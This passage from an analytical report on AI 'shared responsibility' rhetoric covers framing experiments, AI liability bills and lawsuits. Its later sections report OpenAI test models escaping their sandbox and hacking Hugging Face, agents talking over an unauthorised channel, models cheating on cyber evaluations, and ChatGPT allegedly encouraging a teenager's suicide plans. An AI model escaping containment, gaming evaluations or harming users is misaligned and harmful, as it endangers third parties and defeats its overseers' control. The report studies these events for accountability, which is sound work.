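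Experts reacted similarly. Among 641 graduates of a public-policy school, 76% supported the tax if they considered it before the green nudge and 59% if they considered it afterwards. But the effect was easy to remove by telling people how little the nudge would achieve. In the last experiment, this raised support from 60% to 72% among people who considered the nudge first.

The result is not very robust. A direct replication of the carbon-tax experiment, with about 400 people, found a gap of roughly 8 points, which could have been due to chance. Chater and Loewenstein themselves cite a review of many studies in which encouraging green behaviour reduced support for climate policy only slightly.

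*Costly Distractions*, by Hagmann, Liao and colleagues, argues that the two views compete for people's limited attention. In its five experiments, people who had read about individual remedies placed more responsibility on individuals and less on governments than people who had read about taxes and rules. This is the closest of the climate findings to the critics' claim about AI, because it concerns whom people hold responsible.

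Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues (2025), in *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions*, looked for the same effect and didn't find it. They first tested 303 people in Iran and 308 Australian students, who rated ten policies that were mostly individual, mostly systemic or evenly mixed. They then ran a stronger version with more than 600 Australian adults, who were given either eight policies of a single type or a science quiz. People in every group still supported systemic policies and held the government more responsible than individuals. They also saw little conflict between individual and systemic policies.

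The studies might disagree because they gave people different tasks. The carbon-tax experiments had people decide whether to adopt particular policies, so a cheap remedy could look like a way to avoid an expensive one. Ghasemi and colleagues had people rate a list, which they could do without giving anything up. Shared-responsibility rhetoric seems closer to the rating task, since it rarely comes with a cheap substitute for regulation. It could be more like the carbon-tax case if a company presented a voluntary pledge to legislators about to vote on a law.

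Chater and Loewenstein also treat the billions of dollars that companies have spent promoting individual remedies as indirect evidence that such campaigns work. But the spending only shows what the companies hoped for, since companies also pay for plenty of advertising that achieves very little.

### Testing the phrase itself

None of these experiments showed people a company's statement that AI safety is a shared responsibility and then measured whom they blamed for a failure. *Shifting Blame?* (2018) reports an experiment in which people who had received an unfair decision punished more when a spokesperson delivered the news. Spokespersons tended to express regret, while decision-makers more often explained why the decisions were necessary. The recipients seem to have taken the regret as an attempt to shift blame. Calling safety a shared responsibility could annoy people in the same way,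 especially just after an accident, so its effect on blame is hard to guess.

The closest thing to a test of whether the message changes conduct used AI agents rather than people. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had Claude models build software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, working either alone or in teams with a project manager and eight programmers. With the strongest model, the sepsis detection rate was about 59 percentage points lower for software built by teams than for software built by single agents. Agents in teams tested the whole system less often and were more likely to ignore problems or leave them to others. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not close the gap. Naming one safety lead often did, and worked most reliably when the manager also wrote a safety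 document. On a second task, recommending news articles, diffusion of responsibility explained the gap less well. The study tested AI agents from one developer and is only an analogy for companies, whose staff have careers and reputations to lose.

A direct test on people would be fairly easy to run. Everyone would read the same news story about the furniture retailer's chatbot leaking customers' addresses, with the same facts about what the developer and the retailer knew. Only the developer's statement would change:

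1. The developer describes the leak and does not mention responsibility.
2. It adds that AI safety is a shared responsibility.
3. It adds the same sentence, followed by a list of what each company had agreed to do.
4. It accepts responsibility for having failed to test the model properly.

Participants would rate how much they blamed the developer, the retailer, the user and the regulator on separate scales from 0 to 100. Separate scales are important because dividing 100 points among the parties would force participants to treat blame as divisible, which is in dispute. Afterwards they could divide the fault into percentages, as a jury does. Even a small shift in those percentages could cost an injured person a lot of money under a rule like Iowa's. Half the participants should read the statement on a safety page dated before the leak and half in a press release issued after it, since they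 may take the same sentence as a principle on the safety page but as an excuse in the press release.

The sample would need to be large. If ratings of blame typically vary by about 25 points from person to person, an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two statements requires 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (25 ÷ 5)², or about 390 people per statement. Testing four statements at two times would require a little over 3,100 people. That is many more than Bartling and Fischbacher had, but an online survey could reach them in a few days.

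Testing whether the language changes how carefully people act requires a separate experiment, preferably with working engineers. Each engineer would check software containing a hidden flaw, knowing that two others were checking it too, and would get a bonus for finishing quickly. Some would first read that safety is everyone's responsibility, and others that they personally answer for this check. The researchers would also tell half of each group that someone would question them about their work afterwards. If expecting questions changed how many engineers reported the flaw and the wording did not, accountability would matter more than the wording.

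### From words to blame to conduct

The critics' argument is strongest in its last step. People behave better when they expect punishment, and some behave worse when they think their own choice won't affect the outcome. There is also good evidence that delegating a decision shifts blame to whoever makes it. But these findings come from changing people's options or the consequences they faced, and a company's published sentence about shared responsibility changes neither.

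The evidence for the first link, from the words to the blame, is much weaker. The climate experiments suggest that framing can sometimes move responsibility from institutions to individuals, but the attempt to find this effect in Iran and Australia failed. It would be a mistake to assume that the phrase reduces public blame for an AI company or makes its engineers less careful.

The language could still affect conduct without changing public opinion. It might persuade legislators to leave a duty unassigned, or an executive to approve a project with no named safety lead. Either decision would change how responsibility is assigned, which is what the experiments show to matter.

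## How the argument enters testimony and liability bills

Legislators can change who pays for a failure, however the public or a jury reacts to a company's wording. AI companies have advised them on this since 2023, in testimony, in letters about particular bills and through lobbyists. Their advice includes three claims that are easy to confuse, because a speaker can present any of them as a call to share responsibility:

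- Government must share the work of making AI safe.
- Companies should trust users with the tool.
- Developers should not pay for what other people do with a model.

Only the claim about paying concerns liability directly. A company could ask for strict regulation and still expect people to sue it when its product fails.

### Testimony to Congress

Sam Altman first testified to the US Senate on 16 May 2023. He asked for a new agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke those licences. He was asking government to share the work, but OpenAI would also have had to answer to an agency with real power over it. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, asked him about giving injured people a federal right to sue AI companies. Altman answered, "Can't people sue us?" and added that clearer laws would be a good thing. Reading this as a request for immunity would be unfair.

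At the same hearing, IBM's chief privacy officer, Christina Montgomery, asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Under that approach, a company that used a model to screen job applicants would have more duties than the company that trained the model. Two months later, Anthropic's Dario Amodei put more of the burden on developers. He compared AI models to cars and aircraft, and wanted new models to pass safety tests during development and again before release. In September, Microsoft's Brad Smith welcomed a plan by Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, that included licences and a right for injured people to sue.

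Altman's position had changed by May 2025, when he told the Senate's commerce committee that he wanted light federal rules and that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. He also said that OpenAI wanted to trust adults to be responsible with ChatGPT, the remark that Maitra and colleagues criticise. He was describing how restrictive the product should be, not who should pay when something goes wrong, but the two are connected in court. A company that has trusted its users to be responsible can argue after an accident that the user acted irresponsibly, and a jury may reduce the award.

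In two years Altman went from proposing licences to warning against approvals. Both positions fit the sentence "safety is a shared responsibility", so legislators can't learn much from it about what a company wants them to do.

### California's SB 1047

The claim that developers shouldn't be liable for other people's acts became prominent in 2024, when California's legislature considered SB 1047. The bill, by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Its final version required developers to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk that their models would cause or "materially enable" a critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage. The word "enable" was contentious because it covers harm that a criminal does with a model's help.

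The bill would have let the state's attorney general sue a developer whose violation led to death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety. It would have given injured people no new right to sue. The penalty would have been up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. The bill would also have voided contract terms that passed this liability on to customers. Developers would have had to be able to switch off models they directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

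Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, organised a letter arguing that people who abuse a tool, not its makers, are responsible for the misuse. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li wrote that no developer can predict every use of its model. Meta warned that the bill would discourage companies from releasing open models because developers would be held responsible for what strangers did with them.

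They were partly right, because Meta can't close the account of someone who runs Llama on a home computer. But the bill required only reasonable care, and a lab can test whether a model helps people make biological weapons without predicting every use of it. OpenAI and Anthropic already ran tests of that kind.

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill on different grounds in a letter to Wiener dated 21 August, stressing its support for federal regulation. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reports that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, thought only a "clear federal framework" would keep the United States ahead of rivals such as China. The call for government action was oddly timed, since California was about to act. Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill".

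Anthropic was closer to supporting liability than to opposing it. In July it asked Wiener to limit the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. It also wanted courts to consider the quality of a company's safety plan when deciding, after a catastrophe, whether the company had taken reasonable care. Wiener accepted several of the changes, and Amodei then told the governor that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Elon Musk, who runs a rival lab, also supported the bill.

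Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous (Office of the Governor of California, *SB 1047 Veto Message*, 2024). He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. This second objection resembles Montgomery's testimony, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that safety depends on context. But neither objection implies that developers shouldn't pay for misuse, and a bill that also covered small, dangerous models would have made more developers liable.

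Senator Scott Wiener's office said in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* that nobody can enforce the industry's voluntary commitments.

### Bills that would move the cost

In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the RISE Act. The bill would protect developers from civil suits over a model's errors when a professional, such as a doctor or a lawyer, uses the model to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish how the model works and where it is known to fail. Reckless or fraudulent developers would lose the protection. The professional would remain responsible for checking the model's work.

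Suppose a doctor uses a model to read a scan, and the model misses a tumour. The bill gives both the doctor and the developer a duty, but the patient may be unable to sue either. If a careful doctor would have noticed the tumour, the patient can sue the doctor. If even a careful doctor would have missed it, the doctor wasn't negligent, and the patient can sue the developer only if it was reckless or failed to publish what it should have. Otherwise, the patient bears the whole loss, even if an ordinary test by the developer would have caught the fault.

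The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and the Illinois Democrat Dick Durbin introduced that September, takes the opposite approach. It would treat AI systems as products under federal law and let injured people, as well as state and federal attorneys general, sue developers over defective designs and missing warnings. It would also restrict contract terms that limit a developer's liability. A deployer would be liable as a developer only if it substantially changed the system or deliberately misused it. This rule addresses the complaint about liability for other people's acts better than immunity would, because it holds whoever made the dangerous change liable. Congress has passed neither bill.

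The same disagreement appeared in two Illinois bills. On 4 February 2026, State Senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444, which would limit developers' liability. The next day, State Senator Mary Edly-Allen introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026), which would let people sue developers on much the same terms as the AI LEAD Act.

Illinois's SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, puts more conditions on its liability protection than some critics suggest. It would shield a developer from liability for "critical harms" only if the developer did not cause them intentionally or recklessly, published a safety protocol and followed it before release, and published a transparency report when the model came out. The bill defines a critical harm as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also come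 from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from something the model did without meaningful human intervention that would be a crime if a person did it.

So the bill would have excused ordinary carelessness, but only in the worst disasters. Suppose a lab carelessly leaves an important test out of its protocol, and its model then breaks into a power company's systems and wrecks equipment. The owners could sue the lab for negligence if the damage was $900 million, but the lab would owe nothing if it was $1.1 billion. The protocol needed only "a high-level summary" of the lab's testing, and the bill set no minimum standard. The lab wouldn't have to publish the documents if it reasonably foresaw no material difference between the new model and one it had already evaluated.

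Rewarding a lab for following its own safety rules has some merit, but a fine for breaking them creates the same incentive without leaving victims to pay. The bill did not assign the developer's share of responsibility to anyone else, which weakens any claim that it divided responsibility more fairly. Unless another party was also at fault, the people who were hurt would have borne the cost.

Fortune (2026) reported in April that OpenAI backed Illinois bill SB3444 and Anthropic opposed it. Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That overstates it, since reckless developers would still have been liable, as would any developer whose model caused a smaller disaster. PPC Land described OpenAI's support as a notable shift, because the company had previously mostly fought restrictive bills and was now promoting a permissive one. This is the clearest case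 of a leading lab asking legislators to limit developers' liability. The attempt failed when the bill went back to the Assignments committee on 22 May without a vote (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026).

### What three states enacted

The laws that did pass do not address who compensates victims. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reports that Wiener ended a message about SB 53, his replacement for SB 1047, with the words "No liability". The Office of Senator Scott Wiener repeated in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision* that the bill "does not impose any new liability for harms caused by AI systems". Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. New York followed with the RAISE Act, and Illinois with SB 315 in July 2026.

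| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty of large developers | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish safety plans and report on models | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
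| Who can seek the fine | State attorney general | State attorney general | State attorney general |
| New right for an injured person to sue | No | No | No |

These laws create duties that a state can enforce against a named company. In California, Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* lists "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" among the grounds for a fine. Once a large developer puts a voluntary promise in its framework, that promise therefore becomes binding.

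SB 53 lets developers decide what to promise. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the law sets no particular standards and requires developers to describe "whether and how" they handle catastrophic risks. A company can therefore write a vague framework that is easy to obey. The fines are also small, since the strictest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of that.

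Illinois went furthest in checking what companies do. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the final text of SB 315, requires an outside auditor. The auditor and the developer can have no financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must describe any serious departure from the rules and assess whether the company has made senior staff responsible for following them and given those staff enough power to do it. The company must then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The White House Accord also calls for an outside auditor, but the companies that signed it didn't agree to publish the findings.

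These laws give an injured person much less. Suppose a lab in Illinois loses control of a model, which shuts down a hospital's computers and injures a patient, and the lab waits a month to report it. The attorney general could seek up to $1 million for the late report, but the money would go into a state fund, not to the patient. She could not sue the lab for breaking the Act, and the incident report would be exempt from public-records requests.

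She could still bring an ordinary negligence claim, because the Act leaves existing rights and remedies in place. Her lawyer could use the lab's published framework and audit summary to show what the lab knew and had promised to do. The Act therefore makes her position a little better, while SB 3444 would have made it much worse if the disaster had been large enough.

CNHI reports that late amendments to SB 315 clarified that the bill created no civil liability. The amendments drew on requests from the state's emergency agency, the group Secure AI, Anthropic and Senate Republicans, but the report doesn't attribute that change to any one of them. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, according to the Daily Herald, and only five senators voted against it. The two labs had disagreed in April over a shield against liability, but SB 315 left liability unchanged.

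An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act addressed the complaint that developers shouldn't pay for other people's acts. According to PYMNTS, it would have held a developer liable for harm done through someone else if that person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable and a different design or better security could have prevented the harm. This is close to how courts already reason about negligence, and it excuses developers from liability for uses that nobody could have expected.

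### The push in Washington

When OpenAI's Lehane called for mandatory federal rules on 9 September 2026, he listed SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 among the state laws the company had supported. He said models had recently become so much more capable that the company now backed some bills it had previously declined to endorse. He didn't mention liability, so OpenAI was asking government to share the work without taking a position on who should compensate victims.

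Two days later, Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that senators were discussing a "duty of care" that would require AI developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could also block some models, with federal courts involved. The commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that companies were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

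The phrase "duty of care" can mislead here, because in negligence law the injured person can sue over a breach. If only the government could enforce the duty in the Senate's draft, it would work like the state laws, with tougher powers but no money for victims.

Hawley wanted to go further by making AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and by applying the criminal penalties for hacking to both, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). At a hearing on 30 September about AI agents that had hacked outside systems, he compared AI to any other product and argued that when it does serious damage, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible". Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026) reports that by the next day he and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat,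 had introduced the plan as a bill. The senators thought liability would give companies more reason to prevent such attacks, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

Hawley's plan shares responsibility, but it gives each party a duty that fits what it controls. The word "reckless" is the difficulty, because it roughly means that a company knew about a serious risk and ignored it, which is much harder to prove than carelessness. SB 3444 also used recklessness as its threshold, though for almost the opposite purpose. Hawley's bill would help victims if it added a federal claim to the existing ones, but it could leave some of them worse off if it replaced ordinary negligence claims.

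Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that courts could already use state law and the ban on unfair and deceptive practices against AI companies. He warned that hacking laws often require proof of intent, a standard that legislators wrote with human criminals in mind. He also encouraged Congress to hold developers strictly liable, even when they had not been careless.

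Hawley had invited Altman, who declined. OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the previous Friday, and pointed to dozens of recent meetings with members of Congress. A company is free to prefer private meetings, but people who aren't in them can't compare what it argues there with what it says publicly.

On 7 October Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the CLAIM Act in the House. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Third parties could include bystanders, who never agreed to a company's terms of use. On the same day the top Democrat on the Senate's commerce committee released a framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

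### Whether the language shaped the rules

Lawmakers who dropped liability from their bills mostly gave reasons other than shared responsibility, which they would probably have cited if that rhetoric had weakened liability law. Wiener dropped liability after a veto, and the expert group that Newsom appointed afterwards gave him little reason to restore it. According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, the group's report had no serious discussion of legal liability. Having just lost one bill, Wiener had good reason to leave out its most disputed part, regardless of any argument about shared responsibility.

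Lobbying explains much of what happened next. The California committee's analysis of SB 53 attributes a list of cuts to "opposition concerns". Legislators removed independent audits, lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. The opponents included the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, and three other business groups wanted amendments. The industry was divided, since Anthropic supported the bill.

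New York made almost the same cuts. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the maximum penalties fell from $10 million to $1 million and from $30 million to $3 million. The New York Law Journal (2025) attributes the lower figures to pressure from the governor during negotiations. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million and chose Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, as its first target.

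The changes the committee listed were about thresholds, penalties and definitions. A trade group can ask for a smaller fine without claiming that everyone shares the job of making AI safe. Still, lobbying money is hard to separate from the arguments, since lobbyists are paid to make them.

Fear of China may have done more to slow federal rules than arguments about users or shared duties. At the September hearing, Republican senators who resisted regulation talked instead about competing with China. Rick Scott of Florida repeatedly warned that the Chinese Communist Party "wants to destroy our way of life". Kwon had cited the same rivalry against SB 1047 two years earlier. The argument is powerful because it can be used against almost any rule, including a well-designed one.

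Companies' language about responsibility also matches their legal positions poorly. Lehane appealed to shared effort while asking for mandatory rules. The White House Accord, by contrast, places responsibility on each company ("every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as Roll Call quotes it), but it is voluntary and creates no liability. Hawley and Blumenthal, who have heard more of this testimony than most senators, have kept proposing ways to hold AI companies accountable for harm.

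The more specific claims have had a clearer influence, at least on draft bills. The RISE Act would make professional users responsible for catching a model's mistakes, and SB 3444 would have excused careless developers after the largest disasters. Neither is law. Critics who worry about liability therefore have more reason to examine clauses that excuse a particular party than the phrase "shared responsibility".

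Asking government to share the work could also reduce liability, because Congress can override state law when it regulates something, which lawyers call pre-emption. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the Senate's September draft would override state AI laws. Most personal injury claims arise under state law, so whether people could still bring them would depend largely on how broadly Congress words the override.

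Federal law can block injury lawsuits, as it has for some medical devices. In 1996 a balloon catheter burst during an operation on Charles Riegel, a New York man, and he and his wife sued the manufacturer. The US Supreme Court ruled against them in 2008. A federal agency had approved the catheter, and Congress had barred states from adding their own safety requirements to the federal ones. The court interpreted those requirements to include the standards that juries apply in negligence cases. A year later the court allowed a woman to sue a drug company over an inadequate warning, even though the same agency had approved the label, partly because Congress had not written a similar bar for drugs.

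A federal law requiring AI models to be tested before release could protect the public far better than lawsuits do and still leave an injured person with nobody to sue. Congress could avoid this by adding a sentence like the one in SB 315 that preserves existing rights and remedies. A lab that supports federal rules but wants to keep its promise to be accountable could ask for that sentence, which wouldn't add to the liability it already has under state law.

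## Who was made to answer after specific AI failures

When models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems in July 2026, no federal law on AI liability was in force. Officials who wanted answers had to rely on older consumer protection and public nuisance laws. After other AI failures, two bereaved families, an airline passenger and people whose photographs strangers had altered also turned to general law.

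### The breach of Hugging Face

During a test of how well several OpenAI models could exploit security flaws, the models got out of their isolated environment and onto the internet. Over several days they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets, and took some private data.

OpenAI had by then gone further than promising a "community effort" and signed a binding agreement on security, after which California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cleared its restructuring in 2025. The agreement required an internal committee to review each model's safety, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which cites Politico. Unlike anything on OpenAI's public safety page, this promise named who was bound by it, and an official could enforce it.

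Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose models were behind it. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own, under a headline about the two companies "partnering" to address a security incident. OpenAI called the incident unprecedented and acknowledged that it had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the test. But it described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test, and expected such incidents to become more common as capable models spread. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins called the statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". That seems slightly harsh, since OpenAI had identified its own models as the cause only the day before.

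The announcement quoted Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, as saying that "AI safety won't be solved by any single company working in secret." This is close to OpenAI's own language about shared responsibility, but the words "working in secret" make it an argument for openness, which also suits Hugging Face's business of hosting open models.

He didn't think the shared task excused OpenAI either. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, on 25 July he called for "radical transparency" and wrote that he had asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power to build cyber defences. His position resembles Young's in combining a future duty for everyone with a specific demand on the company that caused the harm.

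OpenAI was slower to give details. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, the company's president, avoided questions at a press event on 23 July because the investigation was still under way. The next day OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date for it.

### "For us and for the world"

The report came out on 26 August with a long summary, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI wrote that the incident "should never have occurred" and called it a "warning shot" "for us and for the world". It also wrote that the risks extended beyond OpenAI and needed the whole industry's attention.

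Models from several labs have a similar tendency to hack or cheat during testing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* notes that Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed that their own models had hacked real systems during testing. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Britain's AI Security Institute found that summer that all five leading models it tested tried to cheat on its cyber evaluations, in 8 to 14% of cases.

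But OpenAI's findings show that it could have stopped this incident without help from rivals, regulators or customers. The company already had a system that monitored many of its models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but had not run it on these tests. It concluded that the version in use by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. In a later experiment, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

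OpenAI could also have shifted some of the blame to its suppliers or to Hugging Face, because the models exploited weaknesses in other companies' software. It reported these weaknesses but did not use them as an excuse.

Fault is harder to assign for the warning signs inside OpenAI. In late May, one team saw an agent (a model working through a task by itself) communicating with others through an unauthorised channel. The team also saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about related activity, but Axios reports that the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. After a service failed in early July, the security team closed some of the gaps and testing resumed. OpenAI wrote that the significance of what the first team had seen was "not apparent to the leaders responsible" for that response.

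This is the problem of many hands inside one company. The leaders had authority but lacked the information held by the team in May, which perhaps had no authority to stop anything. The staff on call in June had some information and some authority. Whether the leaders' ignorance excuses them depends on whether they should have expected warnings to get lost, and OpenAI's public account doesn't settle that. It also doesn't identify the first team or name anyone who made a decision.

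In the technical report, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the summary published the same day, it wrote that they "should have", which, unlike "could have", is an admission that somebody fell short.

OpenAI then assigned duties much more clearly. It promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If that rule had applied to the June alert, the staff on call would have had to justify continuing the test rather than stopping it. The company has not published who has the power to stop a run, so outsiders can't check whether that person uses it.

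OpenAI also paused some of the training of its latest models and kept its largest planned run on hold, at what it called significant cost. Evidently, a company can slow down voluntarily if a failure is embarrassing enough.

Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, wrote a 91-page analysis of the models' behaviour, using about 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI gave them. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period was sensible for studying the models' behaviour, and METR called the access an excellent precedent. But the period excluded the warnings in May and June and the detection of the breach on 19 July. The public therefore has an independent account of the models' behaviour but must rely mostly on OpenAI's own account of how its staff acted.

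### Who demanded answers from OpenAI

In early August, without waiting for the technical report, 15 attorneys general led by Brenna Bird of Iowa wrote to Sam Altman about OpenAI's "unprecedented and alarming misconduct" (quoted in MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*, 2026). *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026) adds that they wanted every record, including any notes an agent had left for future versions of itself. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, they also told OpenAI to protect employees who reported harmful conduct and to stop the tests until it could show they were safe.

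A letter like this can't force a company to stop testing. States have also issued subpoenas, which can force a company to hand over documents. On 24 August the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena to investigate whether OpenAI had broken the state's consumer protection laws. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that California opened an investigation in September and served its own subpoena about a month later. Baker (2026) reports in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that Delaware then opened an investigation, a year after it, like California, had approved OpenAI's restructuring. Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach* reports that members of a US Senate subcommittee also wrote to Altman for answers.

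Criminal law was a poor fit because hacking laws often require intent, and OpenAI may never have intended to attack Hugging Face. New AI rules might not have helped much either. A draft bill dated 13 July would have required companies to report certain serious incidents, but only if they happened outside "structured testing". A company could have argued that a breach that began in a structured test was exempt, even though the harm happened on somebody else's servers.

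On 16 November, California sued the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's operating company and up to 100 people or firms that the state hasn't yet identified. Placeholder defendants are common in California lawsuits and let the state add names later if the evidence supports it.

The suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers deceptive statements as well as unlawful and unfair practices, and on public nuisance. Public nuisance is an old doctrine against conduct that endangers the community at large, and it allows a court to order the defendant to remove the danger. In announcing the suit, the California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments, which directly rejects one way of sharing responsibility.

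OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to target it alone for a problem that all the leading labs had found, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). This defence appeals to shared responsibility, and it is weak. A driver caught speeding can't usually escape the fine because others were speeding too. The reply may even help the state, whose complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI can't easily claim to be surprised by a problem that every major lab had identified. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, the company had described a separate incident in which a model got out of its test environment only a day before it admitted the breach.

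OpenAI can reasonably complain of unfair treatment if its rivals had similar incidents and face no similar suit. The remedy is to investigate the rivals too, and Bonta has said he is watching whether the wider industry follows state law.

OpenAI also says it has published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards, and will keep working with Bonta's office on standards for the entire industry, as quoted by Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. But Bonta's office accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations, according to Johnson (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*.

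The two sides also disagree about how OpenAI learned of the breach. According to the complaint by the California Attorney General's Office, OpenAI claims that it found out only after Hugging Face told it. In OpenAI's published account, its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and OpenAI linked the alert to Hugging Face the next day and then notified the company. Forlini adds that OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer worried about its own data, which may explain some of the confusion. A court could resolve this by reading the messages, which is one reason the order to preserve records mattered.

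The state is seeking changes to OpenAI's practices, civil penalties, and any profits from the conduct it objects to. Under the Unfair Competition Law, penalties can reach $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on how a judge counts violations. The models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, and counting each server as a violation would give a maximum of about $100,000. If a million Californians had each seen a deceptive promise, counting each person would give a maximum of $2.5 billion. The penalties would go to the public, so Hugging Face would need its own claim or an agreement with OpenAI to recover its losses.

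### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine's 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In August they sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a California court. They alleged that the chatbot had encouraged their son's plans and kept him talking, although OpenAI's systems had flagged hundreds of his messages as signs of self-harm. Their claims include defective design, failure to warn and negligence.

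Before Adam Raine's death, OpenAI's terms banned using ChatGPT for self-harm and required users under 18 to have a parent's permission. On the day the Raines sued, the company conceded in a post that its safeguards could be less reliable in long exchanges than in short ones. A month later it introduced parental controls. These were sensible steps, and they concerned things that only OpenAI could change.

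In court, OpenAI was much less conciliatory. In November 2025 it denied that it had caused the death, and argued that any harm was due at least partly to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. It cited the terms he had broken and a clause limiting its liability. It also said that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had been at risk before he began using it.

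Defendants usually list every possible defence in their first answer because they may lose any they leave out, so the list shows little about what OpenAI's executives believe. But it does show that when users are held responsible for safety, a company can respond to a user's death by arguing that the user broke what looked like an ordinary safety rule in its usage policy.

"Unforeseeable" is the least convincing word in the list, because OpenAI itself had estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of people using ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That was about 1.2 million of its some 800 million weekly users at the time.

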